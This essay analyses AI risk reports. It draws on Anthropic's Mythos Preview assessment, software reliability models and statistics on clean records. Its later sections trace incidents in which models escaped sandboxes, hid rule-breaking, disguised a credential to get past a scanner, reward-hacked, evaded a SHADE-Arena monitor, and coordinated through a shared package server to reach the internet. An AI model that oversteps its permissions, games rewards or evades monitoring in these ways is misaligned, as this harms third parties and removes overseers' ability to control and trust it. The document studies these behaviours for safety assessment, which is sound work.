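Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is the clearest published case of a developer reporting better behaviour and higher risk for the same model. Anthropic released the model to a limited set of customers in April 2026. In the system card, which describes the model and the tests run on it, the company reports that unwanted high-stakes actions on the model's own initiative had become much rarer, and that behaviours related to deception had fallen by more than half relative to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. It also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

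To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compares the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. The extra scope and skill can outweigh the extra caution.

In terms of the formula, the guide has a low attempt rate but more opportunities and higher severity. The comparison leaves out the success probability, because the guide isn't attempting anything forbidden that a lack of skill would prevent. The office assistant that finds the administrator's password illustrates that factor better. The comparison also differs in consent, since the climbers chose the climb, but the employees whose payroll records the assistant exposed never chose to use it.

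The system card lists three ways the model's greater capability raises risk. When a more capable model acts on bad intentions or a dangerous misunderstanding, it can do more damage, especially if it is good at hacking. It often chooses methods that ordinary users find harder to follow, so casual supervision catches less. And because it can work productively with more autonomy and wider permissions, users have a reason to watch it less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reduces this explanation to the point that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. That is accurate about the severity of harm, but it omits that harmful actions are more likely to succeed when supervision is harder, and that wider use creates more opportunities for them.

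Anthropic attributed the extra risk from Mythos Preview to its greater capability and the new uses this made possible. On every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies and decision-making, Anthropic found that the versions it used appeared to pose less risk than recent models such as Opus 4.6. Reckless or destructive actions were uniquely rare, but their consequences tended to be more dramatic than with weaker models. The table's last column shows the same pattern, with a lower attempt rate but a higher total.

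The evidence that attempts have become less frequent is mixed. An early version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage when an external tester gave it a record of earlier actions that already included small acts of sabotage. An early version also behaved more aggressively than its predecessors in a simulated business where models were told to maximise profit. Anthropic admits that its automated tests struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the most worrying behaviour occurred. The attempt rate may therefore have fallen less than short tests suggest, or not at all, in the situations where an attempt would matter most.

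Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the description "best-aligned". As quoted in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, he argues that Anthropic had only superficially trained away the strategic thinking that served as a warning sign. If he is right, the real attempt rate could be higher than the measured one, which would make the risk even greater. His objection questions how reassuring the better behaviour is, so it does not weaken Anthropic's conclusion that risk rose.

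The success probability in the formula covers only the attempts a model actually makes. If a model learns to attempt only when it is likely to succeed, its attempt rate can fall a lot while the expected harm barely changes. Anthropic tested for this ability with SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Without special instructions, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 3.8% of cases with long written reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. When told to act only when confident, it attempted one of the tasks and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. On a second test, however, the same instruction reduced both the number of attempts and their success rate. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably pick good moments, which seems fair, though a result from a single task is weak evidence either way.

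Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating covers only cases where a model inside a powerful organisation tampers with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later, very large harm more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and smaller harms such as a leaked payroll file. Two months earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Because both ratings are verbal, nobody can calculate from them by what factor the risk rose.

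The company raised the rating again in August 2026, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a September update, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The April rating is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the August one.

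In April, Anthropic also said that it would probably assess the risk as higher if a much more capable model had dispositions similar to those it had observed in its Mythos Preview model. Behaviour may not improve enough to offset the increase in capability. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, a later model, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively.

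### Harder work, wider permissions and less supervision

The number of opportunities for harm depends on what people let an assistant do. A firm that has seen an assistant fail at simple tasks gives it only simple tasks and checks the results. When the assistant does well, checking starts to seem like a waste of employees' time, and someone proposes giving it the quarterly accounts.

Anthropic describes doing much the same with Mythos Preview. Because the model was unusually reliable and well behaved in testing and early internal use, staff came to use it broadly, often with wider permissions than earlier models had and with people stepping in less often. If a company responds to a tenfold fall in the attempt rate by giving a model ten times as much unsupervised work, the expected number of attempts is unchanged, but a more skilled model is now making them.

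Severity also rises as models are given harder work, which usually comes with access to more valuable things. Suppose each harm from the weak assistant costs the firm \$10,000. With about 0.01 expected harms a year, the firm's expected loss is about \$98 a year. The firm then adopts the model with 99% reliability and a tenth of the attempt rate. It gives this model three times as many tasks that may hit an obstacle, and access to records whose exposure would cost \$50,000 each time. Despite the lower attempt rate, expected harms rise to 2.7 a year and the expected loss to about \$136,000, nearly 1,400 times what it was.

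Those multipliers are invented, and a firm could choose others. If it kept the new assistant on the old errands, the whole increase would come from skill. Anthropic did limit some of Mythos Preview's opportunities by withholding it from general release and giving it no permission to manage access controls. But Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in its dangerous scenarios, and that limited access alone could not rule any of them out. Heavy restrictions remove much of the reason for having a more capable agent, so firms face steady commercial pressure to relax them.

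### Steps that succeed or fail together

The ten-step example exaggerates the contrast between weak and strong models if the steps are not independent, and in practice they often aren't. A model that understands a network well enough to find the right server is more likely to understand the configuration file on it. Some networks are also easier than others at every step.

Suppose half of the networks are so badly run that the weak assistant gets each step right 90% of the time, while on the other half it gets each step right 10% of the time. Its average reliability is still 50%, but it completes the route on about 17% of attempts overall, almost always on the badly run networks. Ten attempts give 1.7 expected harms instead of 0.01, and improving to 99% reliability everywhere raises the figure about fivefold rather than 926-fold. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest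 that reliability often varies this way across real tasks.

This objection is correct about the size of the jump, and 926 is not a usable estimate for an actual model. But an assistant that becomes more reliable on both kinds of network will still complete more routes. If success is concentrated on easy networks, the weak model will do harm there that testers can see, so the firm is less likely to be caught by surprise.

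The retry calculation is more sensitive to its assumptions. If the assistant can always get into 1 network in 1,024 and never into the others, a hundred tries on the same network are no better than one. When the chance of success varies between networks but the average stays the same, and the assistant learns nothing between tries, a hundred tries will succeed at most 9% of the time. An agent that learns from its error messages can exceed that figure. How much retries help therefore depends on why the first try failed. They help after bad luck or a correctable mistake, but not when the agent lacks knowledge it needs and can't look it up.

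### Defences that improve alongside the model

The table also assumes the firm's defences stay the same. In practice, security teams install better alarms, and they can use the stronger model to help. Anthropic increasingly used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes, the sealed computing environments where it runs models during training and testing.

A route with many steps can help the defender as much as the attacker, because a defence that often fails at any one step can still be effective over ten. If the firm adds an alarm with an independent 10% chance of stopping the skilled assistant at each step, the assistant's chance of completing the route falls from 90% to about 32%. If the alarm has a 50% chance of stopping it at each step, the assistant's chance falls to about 1 in 1,100, slightly below the weak assistant's chance with no alarm.

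That calculation also assumes independence, this time between the alarms. An agent that has learned to avoid one alarm may well avoid the others, and agents tend to get better at evasion as they become more capable in general. For its most autonomous internal work, Anthropic used two barriers, sandboxes and programs that block suspicious actions. It thought Mythos Preview could likely get past at least one of them, because the model had already bypassed earlier versions of both to do harmless things.

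Monitoring that catches failures works better on weak models than on strong ones. Suppose a monitor detects one in ten failed tries, and the firm shuts the agent down after the first detection. This cuts the weak assistant's chance of success over a hundred tries from 9% to about 1%. The skilled assistant completes the route on its first try 90% of the time, so the monitor has few failures to detect. Anthropic expected its monitoring to detect a failed attempt by Mythos Preview to copy its own weights out of the company, and so to keep the model from trying many times, but it graded this protection, together with the security measures around the weights, as weak.

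The objection has force, but defences have to improve fast enough and in the right way. Anthropic reported that its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, yet it still judged the overall risk to be higher. It concluded that keeping protections at the same level would not keep risk low as capabilities rise, and that it would have to improve them faster. It saw no fundamental barrier to doing this for current and near-future models, but called success "far from guaranteed". It also acknowledged that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible harms. A firm worried about its payroll files would do better to require a person's approval before the assistant uses any new password, because that check applies before the assistant has done anything wrong.

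## What failure counts from weaker versions can and cannot show

The firm might reply that it ran the old assistant for a year and nothing bad happened. Engineers have judged software by its failure record since the 1970s, and they have worked out how much evidence a good record provides and under what conditions.

### Forty, twenty, ten, five

When programmers test a program and repair the faults they find, failures usually become rarer. A *software reliability growth model* is a curve that engineers fit to this decline to estimate how many faults remain. One of the best known is the Goel–Okumoto model:

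*m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))*

Here *m(t)* is the expected number of failures seen by time *t*. *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of university course notes, describes *a* as the expected number of faults that testing will eventually detect and *b* as the rate at which each fault causes failures.

Suppose testers put in the same effort every month and see 40, 20, 10 and then 5 failures. If the halving continues, the total will approach 80. In the formula, *a* is 80 and *b* is about 0.69 a month, the value at which half the remaining faults show up each month. After four months the formula gives 80 × (1 − 1/16) = 75 failures, which matches the observed total and leaves 5 faults still to be found. The testers can expect two or three failures in the fifth month, and a manager can use that estimate to decide whether to release the program or pay for more testing.

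The forecast holds only if the faults are independent and equally easy to detect, and if programmers remove each one as soon as they find it without introducing others. Those assumptions are roughly right for some programs, but they fail in two ways for an AI model that is about to become more capable.

Suppose the program is an AI agent, and besides the 80 faults it has 30 more that cause a failure only if the agent can complete a long series of technical steps. This version can't, so the testers still see 40, 20, 10 and 5 failures and still estimate a total of 80 faults. Their estimate would be the same with 300 of these extra faults, or none, because *a* includes only the faults that testing this version would eventually detect. The overflow that destroyed Ariane 5 came from a fault of this kind, which no ordinary Ariane 4 flight could trigger.

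The result is similar if the extra faults are merely very hard to trigger. If each of the 30 causes failures at a thousandth of the usual rate, together they add about 0.08 expected failures over the four months, so the testers will probably see none. If the developer then releases a version that triggers them at the usual rate, about 15 of these faults show up in the first month, in addition to the two or three faults the testers predicted.

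More elaborate curves don't solve this. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) considers nine of them and recommends trying several and keeping the one that fits the data best. But the data contain no failures from the hidden faults, so a curve can fit perfectly and still miss them. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) describes models that multiply the failure rate by a random factor to allow for differences between the places where people use a system. Such a factor can make the five remaining faults appear sooner, but it can't reveal a fault whose rate is zero, because the multiplied rate is still zero.

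### Retraining is not repair

Programmers usually repair an ordinary program by changing a few lines, so most of the faults they haven't found remain. A developer who retrains an AI model changes a vast number of weights together. This can remove faults nobody knew about, add new ones, and change how often the old ones cause failures, so the count of 75 describes only the model before retraining.

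Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview gives a small example of a fix for one problem causing another where nobody would have looked for it. The company's models had begun refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between sets of training data meant to make agents safer, which had taught the models to refuse prompts written in certain styles.

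Some growth models allow for new faults. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* calls them "infinite" models, because they are based on the assumption that software can never become fault-free if repairs keep adding faults. These models fit AI better, but in them the new faults still come from repairs, at a rate that engineers estimate from past repairs. The next generation of an AI model may bring new data, new training tasks and a larger network, none of which depends on how many failures testers fixed in the previous one. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* concludes that the traditional assumption, that reliability approaches 100% as testing continues, may not hold for AI.

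Retraining can also improve behaviour that testers never counted. After staff saw early versions of Mythos Preview exceed their permissions and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that provoked and penalised such behaviour. It designed these tasks to differ from both its own tests and the real work in which the problems had appeared, so any improvement in similar real work had to come from the model generalising. All the severe incidents of this kind that Anthropic observed involved versions that predated some of its most effective changes. A growth model cannot represent this kind of improvement either, because nobody repaired the faults one by one.

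If a developer trains a model on the tests that produce a failure count, the count can be misleading, because the model may learn to pass those tests and behave as before elsewhere. Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping its monitoring and audits separate from the tests it uses to judge remedies and from its training data. When monitoring or an audit finds a problem, staff build a fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source, and the company doesn't train directly against the monitoring or the audits. A drop in the problems found by monitoring is therefore better evidence of improvement than a drop in failures on the fixed test, though Anthropic concedes that monitoring results still influence training indirectly.

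### A clean year is almost no evidence

The weak office assistant has no failures to fit a curve to. Over a year, it was blocked on 10,000 tasks and tried ten forbidden workarounds. Each had a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten steps, and none caused harm.

If the assistant has no tendency to try workarounds, a year without harm is certain. If it tries them on 1 blocked task in 1,000, a year without harm is still about 99% likely. The firm's record therefore barely helps it tell which is true. A manager who began the year thinking the two equally likely should end it thinking there is a 49.8% chance that the assistant has the tendency.

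Statisticians have a rule of thumb for records with no harm, called the *rule of three*. If the chance of harm on each task is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* tasks without harm, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3/*n*, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

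For 10,000 tasks, the bound is 0.03%. It is correct but far above the weak assistant's actual rate of harm, which is about one in a million. A version with the same habit that gets each step right 95% of the time does harm on 0.06% of tasks, twice the bound. This does not contradict the bound, which applies only to the weak version.

The record looks even less reassuring if the firm uses it to estimate how often the assistant attempts a workaround. Since only 1 attempt in 1,024 succeeds, a year without harm rules out, at the same confidence, only attempt rates above about 31% of blocked tasks. With 95% reliability per step, that rate would produce about 1,800 harms a year.

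More testing of the same kind would help only slowly. Even after a million blocked tasks, a hundred times as many, there would still be a 38% chance that the weak assistant had caused no harm. The firm would need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm.

These figures depend on the steps being independent, as the 926-fold rise did. If half the networks are so badly run that the weak assistant often succeeds on them, an assistant with the habit would cause an average of 1.7 harms a year and have only about an 18% chance of causing none. A manager who initially thought the habit as likely as not should then put its probability at about 15% after a year without harm. A clean year is therefore useful evidence, though well short of proof. A clean record is most informative when the weak model had a fair chance of succeeding at something harmful. Testers can estimate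 that chance by ordering the model to carry out the workaround on a copy of the network and counting how often it succeeds.

### A year with no attempts would be strong evidence

The result is very different if the firm counts attempts. An assistant that tries a workaround on 1 in 1,000 blocked tasks has only a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 of them without trying one. If the logs are complete and contain no attempts, the firm can practically rule out a habit that strong.

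| What the firm counted over 10,000 tasks | Chance of zero if the assistant has the habit | Chance of the habit after zero, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms, 50% reliability per step | 99% | 49.8% |
| Harms, 95% reliability per step | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Attempts, at either reliability | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The last row is the same for both versions because it doesn't depend on whether attempts succeed. Looking for attempts also takes far less testing to find the habit. About 3,000 blocked tasks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, compared with three million for the same chance of seeing a harm.

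Testing weak models can still be useful even if greater capability can turn a harmless disposition into a harmful one. A count of attempted workarounds can support a forecast of harm. If the firm sees ten attempts in a year and expects the next version to complete 60% of its workarounds, it should plan for about six harms a year. Ten attempts are enough to put that figure between roughly 3 and 11. The forecast assumes that the new version will make attempts at the same rate, which the firm can check in the first weeks of supervised use, before the harms accumulate.

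However, seeing no attempts in 10,000 tasks does not mean the attempt rate is zero. The rule of three again gives an upper bound, here 0.03%. An assistant that tries a workaround on 1 task in 100,000 has a 90% chance of showing nothing in 10,000 tasks. Some behaviour that worries developers is even rarer. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview found that the model was dishonest about getting round obstacles, or tried to make such actions harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its completions. At a rate of 0.0002%, a tester would have to read 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Developers can check that many with automated monitors, but a customer trying out a model for a month can't.

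The bound also covers only tasks like those in the sample. Anthropic distinguishes a model that pursues unwanted aims fairly consistently from one with *context-dependent misalignment*, which behaves badly only in certain, perhaps rare, circumstances. If the assistant tries workarounds only during the quarterly accounts, 10,000 blocked tasks from the sales team will contain no attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. No number of recognisable tests would then reveal the behaviour. Anthropic therefore relies more on records of real use inside the company for this kind of behaviour, but admits that such records may lack the strange or extreme situations in which it would appear.

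### How a disposition can escape the count

The calculation for attempts assumed that the weak model makes attempts and that whoever reads the logs recognises them. A disposition can go uncounted in three ways.

A weaker model may make no attempts because it never thinks of the action. Suppose a skilled assistant notices a possible workaround on 1 blocked task in 10 and takes 1 in 100 of those it notices, which gives the same attempt rate as before, 1 in 1,000. A weaker assistant also takes 1 in 100 of the workarounds it notices, but it notices one on only 1 blocked task in 10,000. It would make an average of 0.01 attempts a year, so there is a 99% chance that a year's log contains none. In this case, counting attempts is no more useful than counting harms. To find out whether the assistant would take a workaround it can't find by itself, testers have to show it one, for example by giving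 it simulated powers that it doesn't yet have.

Perhaps more often, the model tries and fails, and the failure is recorded as incompetence. Anthropic found a clear case when it tested part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking. For about 90% of the hacks, the monitor flagged the behavior often enough that Anthropic would have treated it as a severe issue in a real training run. In one of the hacks it missed, the model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way. The monitor labelled this "wasted / inefficient tool usage", although the attempt would have been a reward hack if it had worked.

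This is the same problem as the office assistant's wrong password, and it can ruin a tally of attempts. If reviewers recognise only one attempt in ten and put the rest down to clumsiness, the weak assistant has a 37% chance of a year with no recorded attempts. A count of zero, which should have settled the matter, then lowers a manager's estimate that the assistant has the disposition from 50% only to about 27%. But the evidence is still in the logs, and reviewers can recover it by asking what each failed action would have achieved if it had worked. They will sometimes be wrong, since a mistyped path can happen to lead to the payroll folder. They can treat a wrong path typed once as a probable slip, and six likely passwords tried in a row as a deliberate attempt.

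The third possibility is that the model succeeds and people judge the result benign, as OpenAI did in 2024 when its model o1 got round a broken test container to obtain the answer. That judgment may well be right about the episode. Suppose the expert assistant uses an administrator's password to open a folder that the manager was entitled to see anyway. She gets her figures, the IT department corrects her permissions the next day, and nobody is harmed. But if the log records only that the assistant was helpful, the firm loses its best evidence about what the assistant will do when the folder holds something private.

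Several of the other hacks that Anthropic's monitor did not flag also looked like acceptable work. In some, the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or looked for easy points. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading program accepted it. The monitor passed one more because of an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that describes a certain kind of cheating as permitted during training, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it to other misconduct. In that case the monitor correctly applied the information it had. A reviewer could avoid the problem by recording the method separately from the verdict, so that using a password nobody gave the model is counted whatever the verdict.

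Better records can therefore recover attempts that failed and attempts that people excused. The only cases that no behavioural count can capture are those where the model never thinks of the action. How much this matters depends on the disposition. Almost any agent that can use a computer can retry a failed command, so persistence should be visible even in very weak models. Tampering with the records of its own conduct requires an agent to understand that the records exist and that somebody reads them, so the absence of tampering in a weak model is very little evidence that the disposition is absent.

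### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic draws some reassurance about each new model from the records of earlier ones, using what it calls a continuity argument. Its assessment of Mythos Preview applies the argument to coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims that conflict with the company's intentions and influence most of what a model does. Anthropic reasons that its earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were too bad at concealment to hide such a goal reliably across an enormous amount of use, so there should have been warning signs if one of them had pursued one. It saw none after release. It infers that its development process tends to produce models without such goals, and that Mythos Preview, which came from a similar process, was unlikely to have one.

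This is a much better argument than the firm's appeal to a quiet year, because Anthropic is looking for signs of a tendency as well as for harms. A weak model can have a bad tendency and still do little damage, which is why the office assistant's clean record was worthless. But a weak model that tries to deceive people is likely to get caught, so the earlier models' weakness makes their record more informative.

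The weak point is the small number of models. Suppose a company has released ten models and none has had a hidden goal. Millions of conversations make it more certain that none of the ten had one, but they still provide only ten results about the development process. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten models without a hidden goal rule out, with 95% confidence, only a process that produces a model with one more than about 26% of the time. The ten results are also not independent. Anthropic starts training a new model partly on records of how earlier models reasoned, and it notes that training on a model's outputs often passes on that model's tendencies. This is a reason to expect the eleventh model to resemble the tenth, in its bad habits as much as its good ones.

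Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than in earlier assessments, mainly because the capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. Mythos Preview was also somewhat better at working unnoticed. The argument depends on models being unable to hide a goal, so any gain in concealment makes a lack of signs weaker evidence that the new model has no such goal, even though the older models' records haven't changed. Anthropic put experience with prior models last when it listed three reasons to trust its training process, roughly in order of importance.

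Anthropic was similarly cautious about a related line of evidence. Its researchers had deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But they had used models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and Anthropic said that the much greater capability of Mythos Preview significantly limited its confidence that the finding would carry over.

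Anthropic also describes two situations in which a clean record would mean little, whatever the size of the gap. Someone might have tampered with one model's training data, or a model might do nothing suspicious for many months after release because the risk of being caught was too great. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 would follow such a strategy without first revealing it through some lesser failure. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic found that all its recent models could barely keep a password secret through a long conversation, but it will become less reasonable as models improve.

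The reduction was justified, and perhaps overdue, but Mythos Preview had a different problem. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal, but the model sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. Opus 4.6 had sometimes done the same, so expecting continuity between the models gave the right prediction here. Even so, Anthropic admits that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first used the model internally. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but the company could not tell how that would carry over to real use and had no forecast of what the same habit would lead to in a more skilled model.

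The record behind the argument also turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system in January, during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic discovered this only in August, four months after it had cited its experience with Opus 4.6 as reassurance about Mythos Preview. The incident doesn't refute the continuity argument, because the model had been told it was in a simulation and a single intrusion during a hacking test is poor evidence of a hidden goal. But it weakens the inference that there were no warning signs because Anthropic saw none. As thezvi objects, Anthropic also missed three similar incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records, so it might not have noticed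 subtler signs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly stronger model that the company uses only internally. The report again cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would break the continuity that this argument relies on. The argument is in one respect stronger for Model 2 than it was in April, because the step up from Mythos 5 was much smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

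Outside reviewers have so far been better able to check the reasoning in Anthropic's risk assessment than the record of failures behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the review questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether a clean history supports its conclusion, but they would need the transcripts to check that history.

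A developer can make a continuity argument safer by deciding in advance how far it extends. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions for applying the findings to a later model, including similar capabilities and a similar risk profile. Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so Anthropic could not simply carry the findings over to them.

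The argument is also stronger when the new model is no more capable than the old one. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had already given that rating to Claude Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall. It also checked that Opus 5 showed no worrying new behaviour and had not improved at concealment enough to reduce Anthropic's confidence. If the new model has similar tendencies and no more skill, its attempts should succeed no more often than the old model's, so the earlier record applies almost directly. The Opus 5 rating can still be no more reliable than the Fable 5 rating it relies on.

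## Persistence and working around obstacles, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several incidents in enough detail to trace two dispositions through successive models. The first, goal persistence, means continuing to pursue an objective after failures, obstacles or instructions that would make another system stop. The second, which often appears with it, is a habit of working around whatever is in the way. In 2024 these tendencies led a model to get the answer to a test puzzle by an unintended route, which harmed nobody. In July 2026 they contributed to a break-in at another company by about 700 agents.

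### o1 and the broken container

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's safety tests of the model included more than a hundred puzzles from hacking contests. In these contests, contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system and prove they have done so by producing a short piece of text hidden inside it, called a flag.

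In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) describes one attempt in which the vulnerable system never started. The system was meant to run in a container, a sealed-off environment on a host machine, but a bug in OpenAI's test setup stopped the container from launching. When the model could not connect, it suspected a network fault, scanned the test network and found a management interface for the host machine that a configuration mistake had left open. It used the interface to locate the broken container and briefly tried to find out why it would not start. When that failed, it launched a new copy of the container with an instruction to print the flag.

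The workaround succeeded, but it did not give the model access to anything valuable that it could damage. OpenAI's security did not depend on the barrier the model crossed, and the company judged the behaviour "benign", within the range of troubleshooting it expects of a model. OpenAI also said that the episode had key elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as money or access, because these help with almost any goal. In this episode, when the assigned goal proved impossible, the model gained more access and used it to reach the goal anyway.

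Both judgments seem right, because "benign" describes the result and "power seeking" describes the tendency. The model lacked the skill to do much with that tendency, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, the final version of o1-preview solved 43% at high-school level, none at college level and 7.3% at professional level. The version that got round the container lacked some of the final version's safety training but performed about as well. It had at most 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and OpenAI noted that its agents sometimes failed to change strategy when the first one didn't work.

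Even so, attempts at workarounds were already becoming more common. OpenAI observed that better reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini contributed to more reward hacking than in GPT-4o, an earlier model, on tasks that were poorly specified or that bugs should have made impossible. Most of the solutions the two o1 models found to professional-level puzzles were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. Better reasoning seems to have helped the models think of workarounds as well as carry them out, so the tendency to try them was not constant even in 2024.

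### Mythos Preview's excessive measures

By early 2026 Anthropic was seeing similar behaviour in a much more skilled model. Its system card for Mythos Preview, quoted in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*, describes "reckless excessive measures" that the model took to complete difficult tasks for users. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done.

In one test, a simulated user gave an earlier version of the model a secured computer and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the model gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and then sent the message. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the same system card, reports that the model also posted details of its method, without being asked, on several obscure but public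 websites to demonstrate its success.

The model was following an instruction when it escaped, so the escape shows capability, and only the posting is evidence of an unwanted disposition. The posting is closer to excessive effort than to a workaround, because no obstacle remained by then. It also depended on capability, since a model that could not escape would have had no method to publish.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that earlier versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in under 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic called the willingness to take misaligned actions on difficult tasks undesirable, but did not think it significantly raised the risk of the very serious outcomes its assessment covered.

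Anthropic's training may have strengthened the habit. Before training Mythos Preview, the company checked the tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating. It found and fixed many, but it missed some and trained the model on the flawed tasks. Its monitoring then recorded the model escalating its own access when something blocked it. Any clearly deceptive or very surprising actions Anthropic saw during training were roughly aimed at solving the task, which suggests overzealous persistence rather than a separate aim.

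In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its analysis of the later Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that the model recognised its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. This finding makes ignorance of the rules a poor explanation for those actions. If it is correct, improving the model's understanding of what people want will not be enough to end the behaviour.

### An hour spent getting past a sandbox

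In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff used an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what else the model did.

One of the model's tasks came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results.

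OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The contest arguably benefited, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure. If the method had been a customer's trade secret, the same hour of work would have done real damage.

OpenAI says that earlier models were less persistent, did not find vulnerabilities and gave up on the public submission. This explanation combines two causes. The new model differed in skill if the earlier models searched for a weakness and failed, but in how often it makes an attempt if they stopped at the first refusal. The second cause fits better with OpenAI's general account, in which previous models would simply stop and return to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox. But o1-preview did not simply stop in 2024, so the habit of continuing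 is older than this account suggests, though it may have been much rarer then.

On another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation system. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

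OpenAI paused access to the model, changed its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. One of the changes was training them to remember better, which produced a model that stayed within its limits for longer. Some of the apparent disobedience may therefore have been forgetting, and to that extent a gain in capability would reduce the harm.

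When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations with its new safeguards, it judged all the misbehaviour that still went undetected to be of low severity. In one case, after commands had stopped responding, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end, but its command timed out before taking effect. In another, the model tried and failed to log in to machines belonging to other employees. These events may well have been minor, but both attempts failed, and a more skilled or luckier model might have succeeded.

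### Warnings in May and June 2026

Over the same months, agents in OpenAI's training and test systems were also getting around their restrictions. Many had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let them fetch the software packages they needed from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. All the agents used the same login.

In its August 2026 technical report on the incident that followed, OpenAI traces the first clear warning to 8 May. During training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time and then tried to use the package server to reach the internet. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server.

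On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own, until the server held an improvised message board. They needed only the shared login to do this, not a software flaw. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. The same general kind of attack had failed eighteen days earlier.

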